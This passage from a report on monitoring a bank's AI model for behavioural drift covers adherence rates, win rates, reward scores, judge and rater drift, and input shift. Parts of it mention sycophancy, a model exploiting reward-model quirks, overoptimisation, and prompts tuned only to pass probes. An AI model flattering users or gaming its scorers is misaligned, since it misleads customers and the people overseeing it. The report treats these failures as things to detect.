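and drift is the change in a since release, in percentage points. The bank should report the "unclear" share next to it. This measure requires only the ability to send prompts and grade replies, and it can pick up a change in any part of the served system. It also tells the bank which preference has suffered.

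The adherence rate can be misleading if the judge wrongly leaves failures out of the denominator. Suppose 200 messages contain a false premise and the assistant corrects 180, an adherence of 90 percent. If the judge overlooks the premise in half of the 20 uncorrected cases and marks them "not applicable", the reported rate is 180/190, or 94.7 percent. If the assistant then corrects only 140 and the judge still overlooks half of the uncorrected cases, the reported rate is 140/170, or 82.4 percent. The reported rate has fallen by about 12 points, but true adherence has fallen by 20. The bank can avoid this by deciding whether a rule applies from the customer's message alone, before anyone grades the reply.

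Cut-offs lose information too. OpenAI's grader scores each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and Guo and Wolfe take the median and count 6 or 7 as compliant. A drop from 7 to 6 doesn't change the compliance rate, but a drop from 6 to 5 counts as a complete failure. The bank should therefore keep the underlying scores.

An adherence rate means little unless you know which prompts produced it. Ahmed and colleagues chose 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across their judge's scores, to draw out both good and bad replies. With each developer's own model as judge, Anthropic's models scored 0.816 on Anthropic's specification, OpenAI's scored 0.759 on OpenAI's, and Google's scored 0.64 on Google's. Easier prompts would presumably have raised all three scores. Guo and Wolfe report adherence of 72 percent for GPT-4o and 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, but warn that they didn't weight the prompts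 by importance or by real use. Chan doubts that even the difference between 95 and 98 percent necessarily means anything. A change in the rate is easier to interpret than its level, provided the prompts and rubric stay the same.

### Agreement with held-out preference pairs

The bank can set aside some comparisons before tuning and later check how often a model's scores rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the usual formula, which counts a tie as half:

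accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ · ties) / all pairs

For a language model, the score can be the implicit reward. An API customer who can't compute it can instead ask the model which of two answers is better. With either method, a model that ranks answers well may still write poor ones.

Wrong labels make the measure less sensitive. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong at random, a scorer whose true accuracy is a will agree with 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a of them. A perfect scorer would reach only 80 percent, and a 10-point loss of true accuracy would appear as 6 points. This worry is realistic, because *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that the ratings in two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, often disagreed with a specialised reward model, though the reward model may have been wrong in some of those cases. The bank should have a second person relabel a few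 hundred of its held-out pairs before relying on them.

### Win rate against a frozen reference

A frozen reference is a model version, or a set of stored answers, that the bank keeps unchanged for comparison. On release day the bank saves the assistant's replies to a list of prompts. Later it sends the same prompts again, and a judge picks the better reply in each pair without knowing which is new. The win rate is

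W = (wins + ½ · ties) / comparisons

and an unchanged assistant should score about 50 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate corresponds to a gap in scores, which chess players and model leaderboards express in Elo points:

Elo difference = 400 · log₁₀(W / (1 − W))

If W falls from 50 to 44 percent, the difference is 400 · log₁₀(0.44/0.56), a loss of about 42 points.

Elo points are convenient because they can be added across updates. Suppose the bank compares each version only with the one before, and ten updates in a row each win 49 percent of comparisons. Each update lowers the rating by about 7 points, which looks like noise. Together they lower it by about 70, and the latest version would win only 40 percent of comparisons with the original. The bank would see this decline if it compared every version with the same fixed reference.

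The judge has to see the two replies in random order. Suppose it picks the first of two equally good replies 56 percent of the time. If the bank always shows the stored reply first, an unchanged assistant will win only 44 percent of the time, and the bank will record a false 42-point loss. Random order cancels this bias on average. Clifford and colleagues included every pair in both orders. The bank can do the same if it can handle twice the grading.

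The quality of the stored replies also depends on chance. If they happen to be better than the assistant's usual replies, an unchanged assistant will keep winning slightly less than half the time against them. Running the prompts a second time on release day shows how large this effect is, and storing several replies per prompt reduces it.

A win rate requires only text, and it can reveal a general decline that no rubric describes. But it doesn't show why one reply won. A more flattering version may win more often, for the same reasons GPT-4o's A/B test looked good, so the bank should also ask the judge which reply better satisfies each of the four preferences.

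### Reward scores and implicit rewards

A frozen reward model can score thousands of replies quickly, because it doesn't have to write anything. As with implicit rewards, only gaps between answers to the same prompt are safe to compare, so the bank should average differences:

D = average over prompts of [r(x, new reply) − r(x, stored reply)]

This still gives one number for all the preferences together. If the provider trained the assistant against the same reward model, the assistant may also have learned to exploit that model's quirks. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) treats rewards that keep climbing during training as a likely sign of this. A rise in D is therefore worth checking as well as a fall, and a reward model that was not used in training makes a better monitor. A bank without one can download an open reward model, though it will reflect other people's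 preferences.

A firm that holds a DPO-tuned model's weights can get a score from the implicit reward, the log-ratio between the tuned model and its reference model. To score new replies, it has to use the weights as they were at release, π₀:

s₀(x, y) = β · [log π₀(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Letting the changed model score its own replies would be circular. Suppose β = 0.1 and, at release, tuning had made a reply that accepts the false premise about overdrafts half as probable as under the reference model. Its implicit reward was then −0.07. If later fine-tuning makes the reply ten times as probable as under the reference, the changed weights give it 0.23, so the assistant's average score rises as its replies get worse. The release weights still give −0.07. A monitor needs a fixed score like this, although *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) counts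 it as an advantage that the implicit reward stays in step with the model throughout training.

Recomputing the gap with the new weights on stored preference pairs is a different check, and it isn't circular because raters have already decided which answer in each pair is better.

Even with frozen weights, the implicit reward is a weak measure of preference. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that its accuracy dropped by 3 percent on average, and by 7 percent at worst, in five settings that differed from the training data. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right in 55.4 percent of pairs, compared with 70.0 percent for a strong reward model of the same size and 50 percent for chance. If the bank has a decent reward model, it has little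 reason to score new replies with the implicit reward.

### Length and refusal rate

The bank can count words and refusals in every conversation at almost no cost. Von Csefalvay recommends watching response length during training because it often changes before more obvious failures appear. He suggests investigating if the mean changes by more than 30 percent or the variance by more than 50 percent. These limits are rules of thumb for training runs, so the bank would have to set its own for a deployed assistant.

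Neither answer length nor the number of refusals can stand in for the preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers in its preference data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that refusals did little to distinguish the two. Both counts can still help decide where to look, especially if the bank keeps them separately for each slice.

### Probe sets and live traffic

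A probe set is a fixed list of test prompts that the bank reruns at intervals. Since the prompts stay the same, a change in the result must come from the served system, the grader or chance. The bank can also include situations that are rare in practice. But prompts go out of date, and if employees adjust the system prompt until the probes pass, the model's behavior may improve only on the probes.

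Measures on live traffic cover what customers ask, including things nobody thought to test. They are harder to interpret because the mix of messages changes too. Nobody has marked which messages contain a false premise, so the grader has to find them as well as grade the replies.

OpenAI has measured sycophancy on both fixed prompts and real traffic, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes its results for GPT-5. On fixed prompts that resembled real traffic, the score fell 64 percent, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a preliminary measurement on real traffic, sycophancy fell 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The agreement is encouraging, but a shared error could have produced it if OpenAI used similar graders for both.

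Grading live conversations also means processing private ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which the researchers received only after filters had removed personal details. They ran their classifiers on secure servers, analysed only the outputs and metrics, and reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. A bank with the same minimum could report on a thousand fraud conversations a month, but if it split them by language, some groups would be too small to report.

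### Values in the Wild

Anthropic has measured live traffic on a much larger scale than a bank could. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) records which values Anthropic's assistant, Claude, expresses in real conversations. It defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, and a language model removed those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in Claude's replies and classified how Claude had responded to the user's values. To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations instead of people and dropped any label that only one or a few conversations shared.

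"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's conversations. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9 percent and "transparency" in 17.4 percent, while three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7 percent of conversations and resisted them in 5.4 percent. A few rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions. A fixed rubric might have missed these because nobody had thought to look for them.

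Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8 percent of the time. Yet the results depend heavily on how the question is put. The researchers extracted at least one user value from 45.1 percent of conversations, but their classification of Claude's responses implies that users expressed values in 64.3 percent, probably because the extraction counted only explicit statements. A monitor that switched between these definitions would show a change of 19 percentage points even if users had not changed.

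Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies, and that a single week can't show a trend. The bigger limitation for a drift monitor is that the labels don't include a category for aligned behavior. If "transparency" fell from 17 to 12 percent, the bank would know that something had changed but not whether it was for the worse. The researchers had the same problem with the 20.1 percent of supportive replies in which Claude expressed a value the user had also expressed. They couldn't tell whether this was proper responsiveness or sycophancy.

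Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, comes closer to a monitor. Its researchers grouped the values into 339, labelled 309,815 conversations from three models in 20 languages, and reduced the labels to four axes, including one from deference to caution and one from depth to brevity. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's values so that differences between models would not just reflect what people asked. On the first axis, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59 percent of the time. The difference is small in any single conversation but easy to detect across so many.

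Anthropic suggests running such profiles before and after a release to flag unexpected shifts. However, the four axes capture only 15 percent of the variation in values, and neither end of an axis is the correct one. The differences between languages are more directly useful to the bank. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour, which included challenging people's assumptions, in English and Russian. An assistant built on such a model might correct false premises less often in some languages, so the bank should measure this preference separately in each language.

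The bank's main measures for its own assistant are adherence rates on a probe set, which it also calculates on a sample of live traffic. It keeps the win rate, the reward score and the simple counts as general checks.

| Preference | Main measure | Counter-measure | Slice to report separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before background | Share of answerable questions answered in the first two sentences | Share of opening answers that are false or that the reply later takes back | Questions about fees and payments |
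| Correct false premises | Share of false-premise messages in which the assistant corrects the mistake | Share of true-premise twins in which it "corrects" a true belief | Overdraft questions, by language |
| Refuse personal investment advice but explain general terms | Share of advice requests with a personal recommendation (wrongful compliance) | Share of requests for explanation that it refuses (wrongful refusal) | Investment questions |
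| Be brief | Share of replies without padding | Share of required facts that the replies include | Messages from fraud victims |

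## Checking the judges, reward models and user ratings

The bank's adherence rates depend on its judge, and a new version of a judge can grade very differently. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review submissions to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than for Opus 4.6, released in February, on the same 183 papers. If a bank switched its judge from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, its measured adherence might fall sharply even though its assistant hadn't changed.

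### Which errors cancel

A judge with a constant error can still measure drift. If it scores every reply half a point too high, the release-day average and today's average are both too high by the same amount, so the difference between them is correct.

Pass-or-fail grades are less forgiving. Let θ be the true adherence rate, q₁ the share of aligned replies that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of non-aligned replies that it fails. The judge then reports

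p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.80. True adherence of 95 percent appears as 91.3 percent, and true adherence of 85 percent appears as 83.8 percent. A 10-point loss has shrunk to 7.5 points, because the judge's constant errors multiply every change by q₀ + q₁ − 1. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

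θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The bank can estimate q₀ and q₁ from replies that its own staff have graded.

The correction fails if the judge changes and the bank keeps using the old estimates. Suppose a stricter version of the judge passes only 88 percent of aligned replies. If true adherence is still 95 percent, the reported rate drops to 84.6 percent, and the old correction adjusts this to 86 percent, falsely indicating a nine-point loss. A more lenient version can hide a real loss. If the judge starts to pass 65 percent of bad replies instead of 20 percent while true adherence falls from 95 to 85 percent, the reported rate falls only from 91.3 to 90.5 percent.

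A judge's average error can also change when the judge itself doesn't, because the error may depend on what it is grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared 12 judges with human graders on 2,377 school essays. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher relative to the human graders on strong essays than on weak ones. On another set, the pattern reversed. If the bank's judge behaves like this, its bias will shift whenever the assistant's replies get better or worse, and a before-and-after comparison will misstate how much the replies changed in quality.

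### Setting up a judge and keeping it fixed

The bank should ask the judge about one preference per call. When Sunkavalli's judges scored several criteria at once, the scores partly reflected a shared overall impression. Giving each criterion its own call roughly halved the resulting correlation between scores, from 0.31 to 0.16, across six cheaper judges. A judge that grades all four of the bank's preferences together might credit a pleasantly brief reply with correcting a false premise that the reply ignored.

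The rubric's wording is also part of the measuring instrument, because it can change how severe judges are relative to one another. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics without changing their meaning, the judges' order from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Operators also can't rely on an instruction to set a judge's severity. Guo told the models that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 5.5 still accepted 12 percent of a smaller sample, while Opus 4.6 went up to 92 percent.

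The bank has to pin the judge's model version, prompt and sampling settings together. A provider can still withdraw a pinned version, as happened to Sunkavalli in the middle of the study. An open-weight judge that the bank stores and runs itself avoids this problem. With a hosted judge, the bank should run the old and new versions side by side before the provider withdraws the old one.

It should also keep every reply it has graded, at least for the probe set, so that it can regrade the release-day replies whenever the judge or the rubric changes.

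### What a new version can break

Regrading helps only if the new judge can still tell good replies from bad ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on three pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer version from the same family. The judges scored research proposals in which human reviewers had already identified flaws.

Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Shifting its scores could correct much of the difference in the average, but not the disagreements about individual proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert old scores into new ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews would probably not have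 noticed a problem.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. The judge scores a stratified set of anchors, which are items of known quality that the operator keeps unchanged, and the operator asks these questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the scores fall on one value, or do good and flawed items get nearly the same average? If so, don't use the judge.
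2. Does the ranking differ from the old judge's by more than two runs of the same judge differ? If so, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10 percent of items cross the pass mark? If so, calibrate the new scores against the anchors.

They settled these thresholds after seeing part of their data, so the numbers are a starting point. The anchors can also mislead. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a larger pool of ordinary proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. The bank should choose anchors that resemble its real replies, including many near the pass mark.

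A newer judge isn't necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares eight judges and reports only one robust gain in accuracy between neighbouring versions, from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up.

Correlation, the usual statistic for comparing judges with people, misses differences in how harshly judges score. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Portuguese essays, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The two Opus versions in Guo's study ranked the same 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. For each preference, the bank needs to know how many good replies the judge fails and how many bad ones it passes. Repeating the call makes a judge's score steadier but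 doesn't bring it closer to the human one.

The judge's written reasons can show where a change came from. Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had models rate the remaining critiques. Swapping in the later version's critiques lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Much of the shift therefore came from which faults the judge raised rather than how it scored them.

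### Regrading the anchors on a schedule

A supplier may change a judge without telling anyone, so the check has to continue after launch. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regrade anchors, which are stored replies labelled by humans, during monitoring. Changes to the assistant don't affect these replies, so a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the judge.

The smaller the change the bank wants to catch, the more anchors it needs. Sunkavalli examined five changes of judge version, which moved average scores by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring 20 essays would give at least an 86 percent chance of catching each of the four larger changes, but catching the smallest would take about 100 essays.

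Li studied a subtler change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five live replies, the monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 replies, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

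Having too few anchors can also lead a team to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant. When Li simulated a much harsher judge and used the smaller anchor set, the monitor attributed the drop to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs. The live scores fell far enough to raise an alarm before the anchors provided enough evidence that the judge had changed.

### Weekly human review at Netflix

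Anchors show whether the judge has changed, but people have to grade fresh examples to check whether an unchanged judge is reliable on new kinds of reply. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this for short messages that explain a recommendation by comparing the recommended title to something the member has watched.

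The team began with about 900 explanations that people had marked as pass or fail, with a written reason for each failure. About 54 percent were failures, far more than in ordinary output, so that the team could measure how well a judge catches them. The team then tuned one judge for each of three essential criteria. A second model compared the judge's reasons for failing an explanation with the human's, and the team revised the rubric when the verdict was wrong or was right for the wrong reason.

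During online tests, people grade about 300 explanations a week. The sample covers explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, and it leans towards newly added titles, where the judge is most likely to struggle. At least three people grade each one, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The team then calculates how often the judge catches failures, how often it passes good explanations, and how often it fails an explanation for the reason people gave. It scores each human rater against the majority in the same way. On every measure, the judge has to satisfy

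judge's score ≥ raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

A score below this limit raises an alert and starts a new round of rubric tuning. A person has to approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case they need to switch back.

The judge stayed above the limit on every measure, including on new titles, throughout a five-week online test with tens of millions of members. No re-tuning took place, so the test didn't show whether the automatic response works on live traffic. Five weeks is also short for a system meant to cope with changes over years.

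The limit falls in weeks when the explanations are hard to grade, but it also falls when the raters get careless. Suppose three raters catch 95, 90 and 85 percent of the failures. Their mean is 90 and their standard deviation is 5, so the judge must catch at least 80 percent. If the raters catch 95, 85 and 70 percent, the limit drops to about 58 percent, and a judge that catches only 60 percent would pass. The bank could copy the formula but add a fixed minimum, and investigate any week when its raters disagree unusually often.

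In the weekly review, raters also found problems that the scores didn't reveal, such as comparisons of stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural settings, and explanations that met every criterion but still read oddly. When such a pattern recurred, the experts rewrote the guidelines for both people and judges.

### Reward models and classifiers on unfamiliar text

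A frozen reward model always gives the same reply the same score, but new replies may stop resembling the ones it learned from, which can make its scores less reliable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3 percent of pairs correctly when prompts and answers resembled its training data. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced this to 65.7 percent, and translating the prompts into other languages reduced it to 70.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so altering the answers removed about 30 percent of the model's advantage over chance.

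Random words only roughly imitate a new writing style. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes a more realistic test, which measures reward models' accuracy again after GPT-4.1 has paraphrased the answers in a test set or translated them into French or Spanish. The bank could similarly paraphrase both answers in each of its held-out pairs. If people still prefer the same answer but the reward model switches, the model is responding to style.

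The bank should compare the reward model with people again after every large update to the assistant. For example, staff could choose between the old and new replies to 200 prompts, and the bank could count how often the reward model agrees with them. If it agreed with staff on 75 percent of pairs at release and now agrees on 60 percent, it is no longer a reliable measure of their preferences, even though its weights haven't changed.

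Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that optimising against a reward model makes the mismatch worse. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. Scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while scores from the large one rose and then fell. Adjusting the system prompt until the probes pass is a small-scale version of the same problem. Zhang and Yang looked for this effect when models revised proposals for a judge over six rounds, and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. Longer or more aggressive optimisation could still produce one, so the bank should choose prompts with one scorer and monitor them with another.

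A classifier that reads a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents texts, can also become unreliable when an update changes those numbers. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings and then disturbed the embeddings. At first, a classifier gave a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one about 85 percent of the time. After a disturbance that the researchers call small, this fell to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14 percent, and the classifier was highly confident in 72 percent of its mistakes, so an operator watching for a drop in confidence could easily have missed the failure.

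The researchers created artificial drift by adding noise to the embeddings or rotating them, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The disturbance may also have been much larger than they describe. They report a turn of about 1 degree, but their formula adds random noise to each of at least 896 coordinates. At the stated strength, the noise would be about 0.6 times as long as the embedding, turning it by about 31 degrees. The bank therefore can't use the study to estimate how likely an update is to break a classifier, but the study is a good reason to test the classifier on labelled examples after each update to the embedding model, and not to accept high confidence as evidence that it still works.

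### Raters who become harder to please

People's standards can drift as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found the best evidence of this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and they see the models' names only after voting.

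The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases or models with published weights. For each of 2,231 pairs of models, they compared votes only with votes on the same pair at other times. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 percent over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

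Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when 92 percent of all the votes were cast. That share had fallen by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when few people were voting on a small set of early models, so there is good evidence of a stable ranking only from about December 2023.

Changes in who votes can't explain the whole rise in "both are bad" votes. Among voters who took part over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month when comparing the same voter on the same models. A stricter comparison of the same voter on the same pair of models gave a rise of 2.30 points a month, though from only 11,642 votes. The site identified voters by network address, so some of them may be households or offices rather than individuals. People who arrived later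 were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

The rise was still 1.57 points after controlling for the language, difficulty and length of the prompt, and 1.30 points for easy prompts in English, so harder prompts don't explain all of it. It also remains after accounting for changes to the website. But the log contains no prompts or answers, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical text. Arena's voters are people who enjoy comparing AI models, and they may raise their standards faster than a bank's customers would.

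So a falling satisfaction score is weak evidence that the bank's assistant has gotten worse. Thumbs-up clicks, which helped mislead OpenAI about GPT-4o, are absolute ratings of this kind.

### Re-anchoring with stored replies

Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 frequently judged, unchanged models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three, and one now appeared to be improving.

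The bank can use a stricter version because it can keep the prompts fixed as well as the answers. It should mix unmarked replies from release day into every batch that goes to its reviewers. Suppose reviewers accepted 84 percent of the assistant's replies at release, and now accept 78 percent of its new replies but only 76 percent of the release-day ones. Their standard has tightened by eight points, and the assistant has improved slightly even though its acceptance rate fell by six points.

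That correction also adds noise. With 100 stored replies, the 76 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the bank would need several hundred replies, or several pooled batches, to narrow it. The bank also has to remove stored replies that have become false, such as one quoting last year's overdraft fee, because reviewers would rightly reject them and the bank would mistake the rejections for a stricter standard.

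The bank should ask reviewers for a comparison instead of a rating where it can. A reviewer who sees a new reply beside the stored reply to the same prompt doesn't need to remember last year's standard. But one reply can win a comparison even when both break the guidelines. Chen and colleagues suggest always asking both which reply is better and whether each is acceptable.

### Stricter raters or different preferences

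If reviewers start to reject more of the stored replies to fraud victims, they may have become more demanding, or they may now want something the old guidelines didn't ask for. Chen and colleagues' model of a vote helps to distinguish these explanations. In the model, a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches an acceptance threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. A higher threshold produces more rejections but should leave most choices between answers unchanged, whereas a change in what people value should reverse some of those choices.

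The bank can test for this with stored pairs of replies that differ in one respect. For example, one reply to a fraud victim has two lines, and the other gives the same facts in numbered steps with a telephone number. If 40 percent of reviewers preferred the steps last year and 70 percent prefer them now, while their choices on false-premise pairs haven't changed, stricter standards alone wouldn't explain the shift.

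| What happens with the stored replies | Likely explanation | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject more of them, but choose the same reply in each pair | Higher standards or closer reading | Correct the ratings with the stored replies |
| Reviewers' choices reverse on pairs that differ in one respect | People now want something different | Review the guideline for that situation |
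| Choices drift towards an even split on all kinds of pairs | Less careful or less skilled reviewers | Retrain the reviewers and repeat the batch |
| Only newly recruited reviewers differ | A different group of raters | Compare reviewers who took part in both periods |

The first row combines two causes that the Arena votes couldn't separate: voters may demand more, or they may notice more mistakes. Chen and colleagues propose using answers with known flaws to tell these causes apart. If the bank's reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors this year, up from 70 percent last year, they are reading more closely.

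There is little direct evidence about how people's preferences for AI answers change over time. The Arena study shows a moving threshold, but without the text it can't show whether voters also came to value different qualities. The table is therefore a reasoned proposal. Before relying on it, the bank should test it on reviewers whose instructions it has deliberately changed.

Re-anchoring can also hide a real change in what people want. If fraud victims now need numbered steps, reviewers will mark down the old two-line replies, and the correction will adjust for the lower scores as if reviewers had only become stricter. The corrected score estimates how well the assistant meets the original standard u₀, while the uncorrected score is closer to measuring how well it meets the current standard u_t. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both. Li's anchors have the same limitation because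 their human labels record an old standard. Li advises refreshing them periodically. When the bank refreshes its anchors, it should have people regrade the old ones under the new guideline and keep both sets of labels, so that the old and new series overlap.

A change in customers' preferences isn't enough reason by itself to change the assistant. If more customers come to prefer replies that recommend a particular fund, the stored pairs will show the change clearly, but the bank may still have good reasons not to let the assistant recommend it.

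## Monitoring the inputs for data drift

The bank can monitor all incoming messages for changes in what customers ask about or how they ask, without grading any replies. Either kind of change can raise or lower the adherence rate, as in the earlier example of investment questions. Input checks don't measure whether the assistant follows its guidelines, but they help the bank interpret changes in adherence and decide which replies to grade.

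### Choosing a reference and describing the messages

The bank first picks a reference window to compare new messages with, such as the first eight weeks after release. The window should cover whole weeks and include at least one payday, or ordinary payday questions will look like drift. The bank should also have graded replies from those weeks, because it will need the adherence rate for each kind of message.

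After that, the reference should stay fixed, like the stored replies used for the win rate, so that small weekly changes can't add up unnoticed. Suppose loan questions grow from 10 to 30 percent of traffic, at one percentage point a week, while account questions shrink from 70 to 50 percent. On the index introduced below, the whole change scores 0.29, but each week scores only about 0.001 or less when compared with the week before.

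For each message, the bank can record the topic, language, length and conversation depth (how many messages came before it). Depth matters because models can get worse as a conversation goes on, as Şenol found. An embedding captures some of what these labels leave out. The bank can sort the reference embeddings into, say, 50 clusters, keep the cluster centres fixed, and count the new messages nearest to each centre. A growing cluster may reveal a subject that has no topic label yet.

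The topic classifier, language detector and embedding model have to stay fixed too, since a new version could put the same messages in different categories. These tools also make mistakes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) kept only prompts labelled as English, yet one of their examples from Paris is in French.

Conversation depth depends partly on the assistant. If its answers get worse, customers ask again and conversations grow longer. The bank should therefore test for data drift on the first message of each conversation, and treat a rise in depth as a possible sign that the assistant has got worse.

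### The population stability index

The population stability index summarises how far a set of shares has moved. If q is a topic's share of the reference messages and p is its share now, then

PSI = sum over topics of (p − q) · ln(p/q)

A topic whose share hasn't changed adds zero, and any other topic adds a positive amount. Swapping the old and new shares gives the same result.

In an invented example, the bank sorts its messages into three topics and compares two later months with the reference window:

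| | Reference | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts: share / adherence | 70% / 95% | 50% / 95% | 80% / 95% |
| Cards: share / adherence | 20% / 90% | 20% / 90% | 15% / 90% |
| Loans: share / adherence | 10% / 70% | 30% / 70% | 5% / 40% |
| PSI against the reference | – | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Average adherence | 91.5% | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| Adherence at the reference mix | 91.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |

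The index for March is (−0.2) · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0 + 0.2 · ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29. Adherence within each topic did not change, but average adherence fell by five points because customers asked more of the questions the assistant handles worst.

In June, adherence on loan questions fell by 30 points, but average adherence didn't change because customers asked fewer loan questions and more of the easy account questions. The index was also low, so a bank that tracked only the index and the average would have missed the drop.

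### Reporting by slice and at a fixed mix

The simplest remedy is to report adherence for each topic separately, which exposes the fall on loans at once. For a single overall figure, the bank can weight today's topic rates by the reference shares:

fixed-mix adherence = sum over topics of (reference share × current adherence)

For June, this is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 88.5 percent. The change in the assistant's behaviour therefore lowered the overall figure by three points, and the easier mix of questions raised it by the same amount. For March, the fixed-mix figure is still 91.5 percent, so the whole five-point fall came from the change in the mix.

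The bank should also keep the ordinary average because it shows how many customers are affected, while the fixed-mix figure helps narrow down the cause. In March, 13.5 percent of replies broke the guidelines, up from 8.5 percent. Data drift caused the increase, but the replies were no less of a problem for the customers who received them.

Reweighting can't make up for missing data. If the bank grades 400 replies in June, only about 20 of them concern loans, so the 40 percent estimated from them has a margin of error of about 21 points.

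It also corrects only for differences between the chosen topics. Suppose half of the loan questions are simple ones about rates, where adherence is 90 percent, and half contain a false premise, where it is 50 percent. If false premises rise to 80 percent of loan questions, adherence on loans drops from 70 to 58 percent even though the assistant hasn't changed. The bank would have to measure the two kinds of loan questions separately to see why.

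A topic that didn't exist in the reference window has a reference share of zero, so fixed-mix adherence ignores it and the bank has to report it separately. New topics are also a problem if the bank forecasts adherence before grading by applying its old topic rates to the new shares. That method would correctly give 86.5 percent for March, but a new topic has no old rate to apply. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a related problem in training models on reweighted data, where the statistical guarantees typically become worthless if the old data don't cover the new inputs.

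### What the usual thresholds rest on

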